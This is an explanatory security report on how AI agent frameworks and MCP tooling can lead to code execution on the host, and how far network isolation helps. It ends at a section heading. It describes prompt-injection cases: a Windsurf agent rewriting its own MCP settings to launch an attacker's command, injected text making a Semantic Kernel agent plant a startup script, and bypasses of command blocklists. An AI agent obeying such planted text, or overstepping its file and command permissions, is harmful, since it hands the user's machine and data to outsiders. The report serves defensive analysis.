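# Host code execution risks in AI agent tooling and the effect of network isolation

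## How AI agents come to run commands, and what network isolation means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model only reads and writes text. The surrounding software, called the agent framework, sends text to the model, checks the reply for a requested action, carries it out, and returns the result to the model. Assistants that edit code and run tests, search a mailbox, or plan a trip all work this way. The computer that runs the framework is called the host. Any program the framework starts on the host can normally use the files, passwords and network access of the user account it runs under.

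Letting an AI agent run commands on a host can give an outsider control of that host. Remote code execution (RCE) occurs when an outsider causes code of their choice to run on a machine they do not control. A common precaution is network isolation, which cuts the machine, or the risky program on it, off from the network. How much this helps with an agent depends on how its commands come to run.

### One request, from question to answer

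OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains tool use with a question about the weather. The developer gives the model a list of tools, which are functions it can request, each with a name, a description and a specification of its arguments. One is a weather function that takes a location. When a user asks about the weather in Paris, the framework sends the question and the list of tools to the model. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request that names the weather function and gives Paris as the location. The framework finds the matching function in its own code, runs it with that argument and gets back a temperature of 25 degrees. It then sends the model the tool definitions, the question, the tool call and the output, and the model writes an answer for the user. On a longer task, the cycle repeats until the model makes no more tool calls.

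Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own", so conventional software runs every command on the host. Anthropic runs its web search, web page retrieval and code execution tools on its own servers and returns the results, so these tools do not involve the host. But the great majority of tool calls go to functions that the developer's own application runs.

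The weather request is harmless because the function can only look up the weather. Whatever the model writes as the location, the worst result should be the weather for the wrong city.

### The Model Context Protocol

Developers once had to write a separate connection for each pairing of application and tool. In November 2024 Anthropic introduced an open standard for these connections, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A program that offers tools through MCP is an MCP server, and any application that supports the protocol can use its tools. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls MCP the de facto standard. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that, according to Anthropic, ChatGPT, Cursor, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code were among the products that had adopted it.

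According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the official specification, an application runs a separate client for each server it connects to. (The specification calls the application the "host", but in this report "host" means the computer.) Servers can be local processes or remote services. The specification's diagram shows two servers on the user's machine, one for files and one for a database, and a third on the internet that provides access to outside services.

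The Model Context Protocol (2026) defines two standard ways to carry messages. In the STDIO transport, the client starts the server as a program on the host and exchanges messages with it through the server's standard input and output. In the Streamable HTTP transport, the client sends each message to a network address. That address may belong to a remote machine, or it may be the loopback address (localhost), which programs on the same computer use to connect to each other without an outside network.

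The server's location matters a good deal for security. A local server is a program that runs on the host, whereas a remote server runs its code on someone else's machine and sends the host only data, mainly tool descriptions and results.

Once connected, the client requests the server's list of tools and passes their names and descriptions to the model. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows that list to change, and the NSA warns that a server that was benign when the user approved it may later gain new abilities without triggering another review.

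Under the specification, a server should also not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and the application is responsible for keeping them apart. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) point out in *Breaking the Protocol* that the outputs of all connected servers still end up in one context, the text the model reads, with no record of which server produced what. A hostile weather server cannot query the database server itself, but the text it returns may lead the model to do so. Maloyan and Namiot analysed the first version of the specification, from December 2024. The separation rules in the current version cover what servers can see, but not what the model does with text from several of them at once.

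### Three ways commands run

Some tools are designed to run code. Anthropic publishes a definition for a tool called bash, named after the program that executes typed commands on many computers. It has trained its models on thousands of successful runs with this and similar tools. The model writes a command and the developer's application executes it. Such a tool can run a harmful command while working as designed, so an attacker only has to influence which commands the model writes. The usual check is a permission rule or a person who approves the call. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, but does not require it.

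A tool can also run code that its author never meant it to run. Suppose a tool looks up records by pasting the model's argument, such as a city name, into a line of program code and executing that line. If the argument itself contains code, that code may run too. Microsoft (2026) described a flaw of this general kind, publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-26030, in its own agent framework, Semantic Kernel. A single prompt was enough to open the calculator program on the device running the agent, which is the customary harmless proof that an attacker could have run anything. The NSA treats arbitrary code execution as a class of flaw that arises easily in MCP software, when input that an attacker controls reaches a place where code runs and nothing constrains it. The tool's author can fix such a defect by correcting the code and issuing a new version, but that remedy is not available for a tool that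 exists to run commands.

The third way needs no model output. An application that uses local Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers reads the command that starts each one from a settings file. Under MCP's STDIO transport, the client launches the server as a subprocess before it can ask what tools the server offers, so the program is already running when the model reads the first tool description. MCP's *Security Best Practices* warns that an attacker may put a malicious startup command in the client's settings or hide malicious code in a server that the user downloads. In either case, the code runs with the client's privileges. The guidance requires applications that offer one-click installation to show the user the full, exact command and wait for approval, but it only recommends running the server in a restricted environment. It also describes the STDIO transport as "not inherently vulnerable",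 which some security researchers dispute.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

When a command depends on what the model writes, an attacker has to influence what the model reads. In prompt injection, the attacker does this by placing text in material the model will process, steering it to act for someone other than its user. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives the example of a code repository whose README file (the introductory note that comes with most software projects) contains unusual instructions. A coding agent that opens the file to learn about the project might incorporate those instructions into its actions. The attacker doesn't need an account on the host or a connection to it.

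This works because of how language models process text. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains it in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by comparison with an older attack. In SQL injection, text that a visitor types into a web form becomes part of a command to the site's database. With a parameterised query, the programmer supplies the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine can never interpret the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent safeguard. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), and predicts which token is likely to come next. Nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as material to work on.

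Developers can train a model to prioritize its proper instructions, or they can label outside text as data or scan for known attacks. David C regards these defenses as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He expects them to make attacks rarer but thinks it quite possible that none will ever stop attacks entirely. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. He advises judging a system by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools.

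This argument is based on how models work and does not establish how often prompt injection succeeds. Anthropic designs its models to resist it, and a well-trained model may refuse most attempts. But Anthropic, too, recommends limiting file and network access as a second line of defence, which suggests it does not think the model's resistance is enough.

### Three degrees of isolation

People use "isolated" for arrangements of very different strength. Three degrees are worth keeping apart:

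- (a) The tool process has no outbound connections. The program that executes commands cannot connect to other machines, while other programs on the host still can.
- (b) The whole host has no outbound connections. No program on it can open a connection to another machine, although files and incoming connections may still reach it.
- (c) The system sits behind an air gap with controlled imports. No network route joins it to the outside in either direction, and data enters and leaves only by a controlled transfer.

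Degree (a) usually takes the form of a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and networks a process can reach. Anthropic describes one setup that uses a container, a walled-off part of the operating system, with networking switched off, so any attempt from inside to contact another machine fails. These limits apply only to processes in the sandbox. A rule that covers only the command-running tool does not restrict a local MCP server, which is a separate process, unless someone applies the rule there too. Many setups also deliberately let some traffic out through a proxy outside the sandbox, which forwards requests only to destinations on an allowlist.

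Neither (b) nor (c) affects the loopback address, so programs on the host can still communicate with each other. Under (c), an air gap often surrounds a whole network whose machines may connect freely to one another, so code running on one host inside the gap may be able to reach more than it could on a single machine under (b).

Vendors don't always keep these categories separate. Mattermost, in *Can Agentic AI Work in Air-Gapped Environments?*, distinguishes an air gap from a network with a restricted gateway, but also says that some air-gapped deployments support cloud models over a monitored connection. NVIDIA, in *What Is the Best Open-Source Runtime for Running AI Assistants* (2026), presents its NemoClaw software as suited to air-gapped networks because it can use a local model and block outbound connections. Those two features alone provide (a) or (b), depending on what the block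 covers, and the surrounding network would have to provide the air gap.

### The connection to a cloud model

Most agents rely on a model that runs on its provider's servers, so they always need one outbound connection to receive tool calls. This is compatible with degree (a). Anthropic's container, for example, has no network of its own, but a channel connects it to a proxy on the host, which forwards requests to the model. The strict form of degree (b) rules out a cloud model. If a host running a cloud-based agent is said to have no outbound connections, this can only mean that it has none except the one to the model.

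This exception is significant because every request to the model carries the conversation so far, including tool output, so the host routinely sends out the contents of files the agent has read. Text also comes back over the same connection. If the developer has turned on the provider's web search or page retrieval, web content can reach the model even though nothing on the host can open a web page.

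Degree (c) permits no such exception, so the model has to run inside the isolated network. That normally means using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Mattermost, which sells software for such sites, describes teams that bring in new versions monthly or quarterly by controlled transfer and test them before use. The model and the agent can run on different computers within the network. Amazon, for example, offers its model service inside air-gapped regions that it runs for secret and top secret work.

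### What isolation might stop

Network isolation may limit what executed code can do, but it does not by itself stop the execution. Once a framework has handed a command to the program that executes it, that program can run the command without the internet. Microsoft illustrated its Semantic Kernel flaw with a local model, so the path from the prompt to opening the calculator required no cloud connection. The example did not test an isolated machine, but the steps Microsoft lists can all happen on the device. The agent interprets text, chooses a tool and passes parameters into code.

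Once malicious code is running, it needs a network connection to send stolen files to an attacker or fetch further instructions. Anthropic explains the value of network controls with the example of a malicious file that tells an agent to send customer data to an outside server, which the controls block. The NSA likewise recommends a filtering proxy to prevent leaks, and it covers tool execution under a separate heading, where it advises sandboxes and minimal privileges. Both treat network restrictions mainly as a way to limit the consequences of an attack. Even without a network connection, though, code can delete or alter the host's files.

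Isolation might also prevent execution indirectly, by keeping the attacker's material from reaching the host. A host behind an air gap cannot read a web page or call a remote MCP server, though it can still open a document that someone has carried in. The effect of isolation may therefore differ between stages of an attack, as well as between (a), (b) and (c).

Several kinds of evidence bear on this. Published source code shows what a program will do with a given setting, and a disclosed flaw shows that a particular version could run an attacker's input, but neither shows how often this happens. Experiments with planted text measure how often attacks succeed, but their results quickly become outdated. In tests on models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, Maloyan and Namiot found that 52.8% of attacks succeeded through MCP, compared with 26.4% through equivalent direct connections. Scans count exposed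 machines, and incident reports cover only the attacks that somebody noticed. Tests of network restrictions can reveal where enforcement differs from the rule. The record of attacks on air-gapped systems mostly predates AI agents, so it bears on (c) by analogy.

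## What the published code shows: settings that start programs

A local MCP server starts when the client runs a command from its settings file. The MCP project publishes its software development kits, the code libraries that developers use to add MCP to an application. Their code runs any command it receives, even one unrelated to MCP. How an outsider could get a command into the settings depends on the application built around the kit. A public dispute in 2026 was largely about this difference between the kit's behavior and the application's.

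### From a settings entry to a running program

Cantina, a security company, published an analysis of the official Python and TypeScript kits. In both, the entry for a local server has fields for the command (the program to run), its arguments, and the environment variables (named values, sometimes including passwords) that the program receives when it starts. A typical entry has Python as the command and a file containing the server's code as the argument. The kit passes these fields to the operating system, which starts the program. The kit then exchanges messages with the program.

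The TypeScript kit starts the program directly, without a shell (the program that interprets typed command lines). This prevents attackers from using special characters to add a second command to a harmless one, but it doesn't help when the attacker chooses the program. The launch code that Cantina reproduces doesn't check which program the entry names. An adapter in LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, passes the same fields along and checks only that a command and its arguments are present.

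According to OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the client runs the command first, then returns a working connection if the new process is an MCP server and an error if it isn't. This check comes too late to prevent harm. If an entry names a program that deletes a folder, the folder is gone before the client reports that it could not connect to the server. A user who sees only the error might reasonably assume that nothing had happened.

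flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a post on a security blog, sums this up as executing first and validating second. That is accurate, but swapping the two steps is not an available fix. A client learns whether a program supports MCP by exchanging messages with it, and the program has to be running to do that. Any earlier check would have to examine something else, such as the text of the command, a list of approved servers or a signature on the program file.

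A host can start a local program without a network, because the operating system loads the program from disk. Some entries need a connection because their command downloads the server's package from a public registry and runs it in one step, a practice Cantina advises companies to avoid. Such an entry would fail on an offline host unless the package was already there or available from an internal copy of the registry. But an attacker who can write the entry doesn't need a download, since operating systems come with programs that can delete or overwrite files. OX's example of a malicious entry is a command that deletes files.

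### OX Security's disclosure

OX Security is an Israeli company that sells tools for securing application code. According to Muncaster (2026) in *AI Autopsy*, its researchers noticed the problem while examining the open-source project GPT Researcher and traced it to the MCP kits. They contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026 and published their findings on 15 April.

Wondrasek (2026), in *How the OX Security Audit Exposed 7,000 Plus MCP Servers, 14 CVEs*, writes that the audit began in November 2025 and had three parts: automated scans of public servers, hands-on attacks on a sample, and coordinated reports to the vendors. In the attacks, the team studied how each application handled MCP settings, then tried to insert its own command into them. It also submitted a test server to 11 MCP marketplaces, the online directories where users find servers to install.

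OX made more than 30 reports to vendors and maintainers, which it says led to more than 10 CVEs. The table in its main announcement has ten rows, but two products share one CVE number. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* gives those products separate numbers and lists twelve CVEs from the company's own reports, plus five that other researchers had obtained for similar flaws in single products during 2025 and 2026. Those five show that people outside OX's campaign had found the same weakness. All of these CVEs are for particular applications and tools, and the launch code in the kits has no CVE of its own.

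The headline figures measure very different things:

- **Six live services.** This is a count, and the best supported of the figures. OX Security reports that it ran commands on six production platforms with real users. Muncaster and flyingpenguin both write that the team took over thousands of public servers, but OX's technical posts claim only the six.
- **More than 7,000 public servers.** This is also a count. flyingpenguin gives it as 7,374 and attributes it to Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. flyingpenguin calls these servers confirmed as vulnerable, whereas Wondrasek describes the figure as the number OX scanned. A Shodan result shows that software is reachable, which is not enough to establish that a given installation would run a stranger's command.
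- **Up to 200,000 instances.** This is an estimate. Wondrasek says it includes private deployments, which no outside scan can count, and OX's posts don't explain how the company arrived at it.
- **More than 150 million downloads.** This appears to be a sum of counts. flyingpenguin gives 73 million downloads for the official Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM (software that gives applications one interface to many models) and 22 million for FastMCP (a library for building MCP software), which add up to 152 million. OX Security, on its report page, instead attributes the 150 million to the MCP kits in four programming languages.

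The download figure is a poor measure of how many computers are at risk, whichever description is right. LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the Python kit, so one installation can count toward more than one package's total, and automated build systems download the same packages repeatedly. Many applications that include a kit will never accept a settings entry from an outsider.

The flaw affects software that starts MCP servers, so headlines about "200,000 MCP servers" are confusing. A server that only answers requests has no setting that starts programs. In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, Smimite checked the MCP server that ships with CISO Assistant, a security compliance product, and found that it never starts another server or reads a list of servers to start, so OX's finding could not apply to it. The machines at risk run agent platforms, code editors and similar applications,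 some of which are also servers in the everyday sense.

### Who can change the setting

In the intended use, the person who writes the settings entry owns the host or works on it. That person can already run programs there, so the entry gives them no new power. An outsider has to trick them into adding it. Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, described attackers spreading malicious settings through links and social engineering. The proposal made MCP's consent rule for one-click installation a formal requirement. The rule's value depends on whether the user understands the command on the screen, and MCP's guidance warns that attackers can disguise a malicious command as legitimate by making it convoluted.

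Many agent platforms run on a shared server and let users add MCP servers through a web form. If the platform accepts local MCP servers, a user can choose a program to run on someone else's computer. In LiteLLM, the attacker needed an account. Bisheng, another agent platform, also required an account, but anyone could register. Others, including Langflow, required no real login. The consent rule doesn't help in these cases, because the attacker is the person who would see the warning.

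Letta, a platform for building agents with long-term memory, offered only remote MCP servers in its web interface, but the software behind the interface still accepted local ones. OX used an ordinary account to request a local server and run a command on Letta's production systems. OX says Letta has since fixed its hosted service, but the advisory still lists all versions of the open-source software as affected.

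The developers of Flowise, a tool for building agents, had recognised the danger and filtered what users could enter. OX bypassed the filter, and the flaw was recorded as CVE-2026-40933. The case matters to the dispute because the developers had done roughly what Anthropic expects of them.

Blocking outbound connections does not prevent an attack through a web form, because the attacker's request arrives as an incoming connection and starts the program on the host. An air gap keeps out attackers on the internet, but not someone already inside the isolated network.

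Marketplaces offer attackers a different route, which doesn't need a faulty settings entry because the harmful code is inside the server the user chose. OX Security says that 9 of the 11 marketplaces it tried accepted its test server, and names GitHub's managed registry as the only one that blocked it. Wondrasek's account misreports this as nine registries containing malicious entries, a much more alarming claim that OX did not test. OX's result shows that review at upload was weak, but not how many users would have installed the server or how many real attackers had exploited the same weakness.

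The remaining route is through the agent itself. Coding assistants can edit files, and the MCP settings are usually a file, so an attacker may be able to add a server by prompt injection, without direct access to the host. OX demonstrated this in Windsurf, an AI code editor (CVE-2026-30615). Windsurf processed web content that the attacker controlled, changed its own MCP settings, and ran the new "server" command on the user's computer without asking the user to approve anything.

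Once Windsurf had read the malicious text, this attack needed no further action from the user. OX calls it a zero-click attack, but that term usually means the victim does nothing, and in OX's own description the user first visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt that looks legitimate. The attack is still serious because developers often copy text from websites into their tools.

OX found related weaknesses in Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini-CLI and GitHub Copilot, but each required at least one user approval before the settings changed. In its announcement, OX mentions Cursor alongside Windsurf under zero-click attacks but later states that only Windsurf required no interaction. Several vendors consider the approval sufficient. OX objects that a user may approve an edit without knowing what it contains, which is a fair criticism of a prompt that doesn't show the command.

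Cantina describes an advisory for a similar, earlier problem in Cursor, where prompt injection could lead the agent to write a new server entry and so run code on the user's machine. Cursor fixed this by stopping the agent from writing to sensitive MCP files without approval. A client can evidently close this route without changing the kits.

Network isolation is more likely to prevent the Windsurf attack than the attacks on web forms, because the Windsurf attacker's text came from a website. An offline editor could not have loaded that page, though it could still read a planted file in a project that someone had copied onto the host.

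### Whose job is it to check the command?

Nobody in the dispute denies that the kits run whatever command they receive. In a reply to OX that flyingpenguin quotes, Anthropic called this an explicit part of how such servers work and added that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". According to OX, Anthropic also declined to change the protocol and said that developers are responsible for checking the input. LangChain and the FastMCP project gave much the same answer.

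There is a good argument for this view. The purpose of the STDIO transport is to start a program, and programming languages have long included functions that do the same. Such a function receives only the finished text, with no record of whether it came from the developer or from a stranger's web form. Only the application has that information. Anthropic also did not hide the danger, since the official guidance on malicious startup commands predates OX's publication. Cantina quotes notes from a maintainers' meeting on 31 March 2026: "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution."

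OX responds that many competent teams made the same mistake, which suggests a problem with the kits they were given. It says nothing in the kits alerted developers that a settings field could become a way into the host. The Python code that Cantina reproduced partly supports this. The note beside the command field describes it as the executable that starts the server and contains no warning about untrusted input. Wondrasek reports that OX also cited the "Secure by Design" principles of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which say that software makers should provide safe defaults and not leave the work to their customers.

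OX asked for a mandatory flag with which developers would acknowledge that a command could be dangerous. It also asked that commands run only if they are declared in a manifest, a fixed list that comes with the application. It proposed that the kits block high-risk programs by default and that marketplaces require a signed security manifest from a verified developer.

Some of these proposals would help more than others. A flag would make developers stop and think, but the kit has no way to identify which commands come from outsiders, so either every command would need the flag or developers would have to judge when to use it. OX's sample code uses the flag with a fixed, harmless command. Developers would probably soon add it by habit. Default blocking would be a filter, and the Flowise case is a reason to be cautious about filters, whoever writes them.

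The manifest is the most promising idea. If an application can start only the servers its developer has listed, neither a web form nor an agent can introduce a new program, as long as the agent can't edit the list. Cantina recommends a similar application-level design in which the user picks an approved server by name and the platform looks up the command. But code editors are partly meant to let users add servers of their choice, so their developers would have to turn the restriction off or let users extend the list. Letting users extend the list would again raise the question of who can change the setting.

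A change to the kits would protect a project only after that project adopted the new version, so OX overstates the effect when it says that one change would "instantly" protect every project that depends on the kits. Projects that need freely chosen commands would have to opt out. A manifest also would not make a malicious server safe once someone had approved it.

Some reviewers accept OX's evidence but not its description of the flaw. Smimite attributes the flaw to applications that let untrusted input reach their launch settings, and thinks the phrase "the core of MCP" slightly overstates the case. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University whom Muncaster interviewed, says the flaw "looks more like an application-level input validation failure". He still thinks the findings deserve serious attention, partly because Anthropic's position means the flaw must be fixed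 separately in thousands of applications, so mistakes will persist for years.

Smimite also notes that Anthropic's Python kit is absent from the list of affected products, but this point is weaker. The component he names is the part of the kit for building servers, while the launch code is in the part for building clients, and OX does list the Model Context Protocol among the projects that rejected its reports. The parties also have commercial interests. OX and Cantina sell products or services for finding such flaws, flyingpenguin's author promotes a competing gateway, Smimite was writing about his own product's safety, and Anthropic created the protocol.

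The narrower description fits the evidence better. OX announced that the flaw allows command execution on "any system running a vulnerable MCP implementation", but every demonstrated attack also needed a way for an outsider to influence the settings or supply the server. An application with a fixed command and no such way in is not exposed to this flaw. Anthropic's phrase "secure default" is also too broad. The phrase fits a personal computer whose owner controls the settings, but not a shared web platform, and the kits run the command the same way on both. The repeated failures are a good reason to add safer options to the kits, even if the decisive error in each case was in the application.

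Vendors also told OX that they declined to act because the command runs inside a sandbox and can't reach other users' data. OX concedes this but replies that an attacker could still mine cryptocurrency, relay traffic through the machine or use its computing power for free. The first two depend on an outbound connection, so a sandbox without one would remove most of their value, though the command would still run.

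### Changes since the disclosure

Anthropic's documented response to OX's initial report was to update its security policy to say that STDIO adapters "should be used with caution". The update did not change the code, and OX said it fixed nothing. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that Anthropic had donated MCP to the Linux Foundation in December 2025. Anthropic was therefore no longer the protocol's sole owner when OX made its requests, although OX still held it responsible.

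The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol's security policy is more explicit about what the kits don't protect against. A malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and the transport "is not a sandbox". Anyone who runs servers with reduced privileges is responsible for enforcing that separation. The policy excludes reports that show only that a local server and its client can crash or overload each other, but it still accepts reports of sandbox escapes and of flaws exploitable over a remote connection.

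Wondrasek found no commitment to a command manifest or allowlist in the Model Context Protocol as of May 2026. Among other changes, the specification published on 28 July removed the opening exchange in which client and server sent details about themselves, so each request now carries that information, according to Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update*. For local servers, however, the protocol still specifies a "client-launched subprocess", and the start-up order has not changed.

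The fixes have been made in individual applications, so each protects one product, and a developer who builds a new platform on the kits still has to add the same protection. LiteLLM 1.83.7 restricted the commands that users can supply. OX lists Bisheng and DocsGPT, which lets users question their documents, as patched. Upsonic, another agent framework, added a warning. Windsurf's status is unclear. In Muncaster's article of 6 May, an OX researcher said that the company had not responded and the flaw remained open, but on 22 May Wondrasek listed it as patched, without giving a version number.

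## Disclosed flaws in which model output became code or files on the host

In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported flaws in which several popular agent frameworks used values from the model's tool calls as program code, commands, or file save locations. These flaws depend on model output, whereas a malicious MCP setting can start a program before the model has processed any input.

Such a disclosure is good evidence that model output can reach the host under the stated conditions. It is weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed, because researchers choose the model they test, can reword a prompt until it works, and rarely report a success rate.

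### An old flaw with a new source

Security researchers call these flaws "taint-style". *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) defines them as untrusted input flowing into a sensitive operation. They are much older than AI agents, and researchers have studied them in operating systems, web applications and device software. With agents, the untrusted input can come from the model.

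A tool argument can be as unsafe as the form input that web developers have learned to distrust, even though it comes from a model the developer chose and arrives in the format the developer specified. The format for a city name, for example, usually requires only that the value be text, so the value could be a line of program code. Whoever wrote the last web page the model read may have influenced that value.

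### A hotel search that could run code

Microsoft demonstrated CVE-2026-26030 with a small hotel finder built on Semantic Kernel. The app stores its hotel records in an in-memory vector store, a database held in the program's memory that finds records by similarity of meaning. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls the search tool with "Paris" as the city. The tool discards hotels in other cities, then ranks the rest by how well they match the request.

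The flaw was in how the tool filtered hotels by city. The framework wrote a one-line Python condition that compared each hotel's city with the value supplied by the model, then had Python evaluate the line. If that value contained punctuation that ended the city name early, Python treated what followed as code.

According to Microsoft, the attack works only if the attacker can influence the agent's inputs through prompt injection and the agent uses the search plugin with the in-memory store and its default settings. On a public hotel site, any visitor can message the agent, but if only the owner uses it, the attacker has to plant text where the model will read it.

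Before evaluating the line, Semantic Kernel checked that it was a single expression of the expected type and searched it for forbidden names. It also withheld Python's built-in functions during the evaluation. Microsoft's researchers bypassed all of these safeguards. The blocklist lacked some of the names they needed, and their code fitted inside an expression of the permitted type. Withholding the built-in functions didn't stop them, because ordinary Python objects offer indirect routes to the rest of the language. Python has many such routes, and a blocklist covers only those its author knows about.

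The fix has four parts:

- The filter may contain only safe kinds of expression, such as comparisons, arithmetic and fixed values.
- It may call only functions on an allowlist.
- A blocklist covers the attributes that lead from one Python object to the rest of the language.
- The only name that may stand on its own is the one for the record under examination.

Three of these rules define what the filter may contain, so the framework rejects unfamiliar tricks by default. The blocklist remains, but the filter's safety no longer depends mainly on it.

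The framework still appears to treat the filter as program text. For a simple match on a city, ordinary code could compare two values without evaluating any text as code. This would protect the tool in the way a parameterised query protects a database.

Version 1.39.4 of the Python package fixes the flaw. For anyone unable to upgrade, the CVE Program's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) recommends not using the in-memory store in production. Developers often use such stores for prototypes, so far fewer agents may be exposed than the framework's popularity suggests.

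The execution step used no network, because Python ran on the same machine as the framework. The official record still gives the attack vector as "network", which could mislead someone deciding whether an isolated machine is safe. Here the term means that a remote visitor can send the prompt, not that the code needs a connection to run.

### A file transfer that undid the sandbox

The other Semantic Kernel flaw, CVE-2026-25592, affected agents whose developers had already moved risky code off the host. A Semantic Kernel plugin runs the model's Python code in a sandbox in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The sandbox has its own file system, and code inside it can't access the host. The plugin also includes functions that run on the host and transfer files into and out of the sandbox.

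In the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, the download function had accidentally been labeled as one the model could call. The model could therefore choose where on the host to save the file, and nothing checked the location.

This bypassed the sandbox because the download function ran outside it, with the agent's permissions on the host, so an attacker didn't need to find a weakness in the sandbox itself. In Microsoft's example, injected text leads the agent to create a script in the sandbox, where it can't harm the host, and then save it to the host's Windows startup folder, so that it runs the next time the user signs in. Microsoft calls the result full host compromise. A program started this way would normally have only that user's rights, though these usually include access to the user's files and saved passwords.

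The upload function in both the .NET and Python editions accepted any file path on the host, so injected text could make the agent copy private keys or other credentials into the sandbox.

Microsoft removed the label from the download function, so the model can no longer call it, and says this alone breaks the attack. For developers who call the function from their own code, it also added a check that resolves the file's full path and compares it with a list of permitted folders. It added similar protection for uploads, but developers have to switch it on. For those who could not upgrade, the CVE Program's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) describes a filter that inspects the file location before either function runs.

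The .NET fix is in version 1.71.0. OSV's *Semantic Kernel has Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, also lists versions of the Python package before 1.39.3 as affected. Its advisory text mentions only .NET, so the Python listing may refer to the upload function. Python users who have installed 1.39.4 for the hotel-search flaw have both fixes.

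The network mattered in this case because the script started out in the cloud and the host had to connect to Azure to fetch it. Blocking all outbound connections would have prevented the download, but it would also have made the cloud sandbox unusable. A rule that allowed connections only to the sandbox service would have let the script through, because the transfer looks like normal use of the plugin. Once the file was on the disk, Windows could run it without a network connection.

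### A fallback to a weaker sandbox

A sandbox also gives no protection when the software stops using it without warning. This happened in CrewAI, an open-source framework in which several agents collaborate on a task. The CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026, VU#221883) describes four flaws that Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata reported. The center, at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates flaw disclosure between researchers and vendors.

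CrewAI's code interpreter tool ran the model's Python code in a Docker container. If the tool could not reach Docker, it ran the code in a weaker sandbox written in Python. That sandbox blocked some Python modules but not the one for calling C functions, which code could use to escape the sandbox's restrictions (CVE-2026-2275).

According to the CERT Coordination Center, CVE-2026-2287 arose because CrewAI did not properly check that Docker was still running. CrewAI replied that the tool checked before each execution and that its documentation described the fallback used when Docker was unavailable. But it conceded that users might expect Docker's protection throughout, and that a silent fallback could leave their code less isolated than they thought. The two CVEs are close to being one design error, since a tool that is supposed to run code in a container should not run it without one.

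An agent was exposed only if its developer had allowed code execution or added the tool, and the attacker had to influence the agent through prompt injection. For CVE-2026-2275, Docker had to be unavailable as well. The center's note says an attacker can also bypass the sandbox on machines that use Docker, but it doesn't explain how the attacker would trigger the fallback there.

The remaining two flaws do not run code, but an attacker could use either to steal credentials. A tool for loading data files would read any file on the server (CVE-2026-2285). Several search tools would fetch any address they received (CVE-2026-2286), a flaw called server-side request forgery (SSRF). It lets an outsider send requests through the server, which can often reach internal systems that the outsider cannot.

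The main text of the center's note still says that no complete patch is available, but the note also includes a CrewAI statement, dated 20 May 2026, that current releases fix all four flaws. CrewAI's release notes support that statement. Version 1.14.0 removed the code interpreter and added checks on file locations and web addresses. CrewAI says these checks now cover more than 20 tools, although a setting can switch them off.

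CrewAI's documentation page for the old tool, *CodeInterpreterTool*, now directs developers to dedicated sandbox services such as E2B and Modal, which normally run code on other companies' machines. This protects the host better than the old fallback did, but developers at an air-gapped site would have to provide their own sandbox.

The file reader and the fallback that ran Python on the host both needed no network. The forged requests did use one, but they could go to internal addresses, so an air gap around a whole network would not necessarily stop them.

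### Filters in front of a command line

Some agents run commands directly on the host and rely on a filter to reject dangerous ones. MS-Agent, a framework from the AI model platform ModelScope, has a shell tool that checks each command against a list of forbidden patterns. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026), an attacker can write commands that do the same harm without matching any of the patterns (CVE-2026-2256).

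An attack succeeds if a user asks MS-Agent to summarize a document or analyze code that contains the attacker's text, and the model passes the harmful command to the tool. The command runs with all the agent's privileges. It could change system files, copy data or help the attacker move to other machines.

MS-Agent's filter failed for much the same reason as Semantic Kernel's. A shell accepts many spellings of the same command and rewrites the text before running it, so the filter and the shell may interpret the same line differently. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that the security company Adversa AI found ways past the command filters of ten popular agents, which suggests that MS-Agent's developers were not unusually careless.

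But MS-Agent's developers can't solve the problem by allowing only a few safe expressions, as the hotel search's fix does, because a shell tool has to run commands. The CERT Coordination Center recommends replacing the list of forbidden patterns with a strict allowlist, isolating the tool more strongly, and giving the agent as few privileges as possible. It also advises users to run MS-Agent only where they trust or have checked everything it reads, which rules out many of the tasks people want an agent to do.

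The center told ModelScope about the flaw on 15 January 2026 and had received no statement when it published on 2 March. In July, OSV's *MS-Agent vulnerable to Command Injection* (2026) listed every version up to 1.6.0rc1 as affected and named no fixed version. ModelScope's *Security Policy* treats prompt injection that leads to unsafe tool use as a security problem, but the project had published no security advisories as of April.

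The command could run without a network because the filter and the shell are both on the host. An offline MS-Agent could run it after opening a document with planted text.

### Approved commands with harmful arguments

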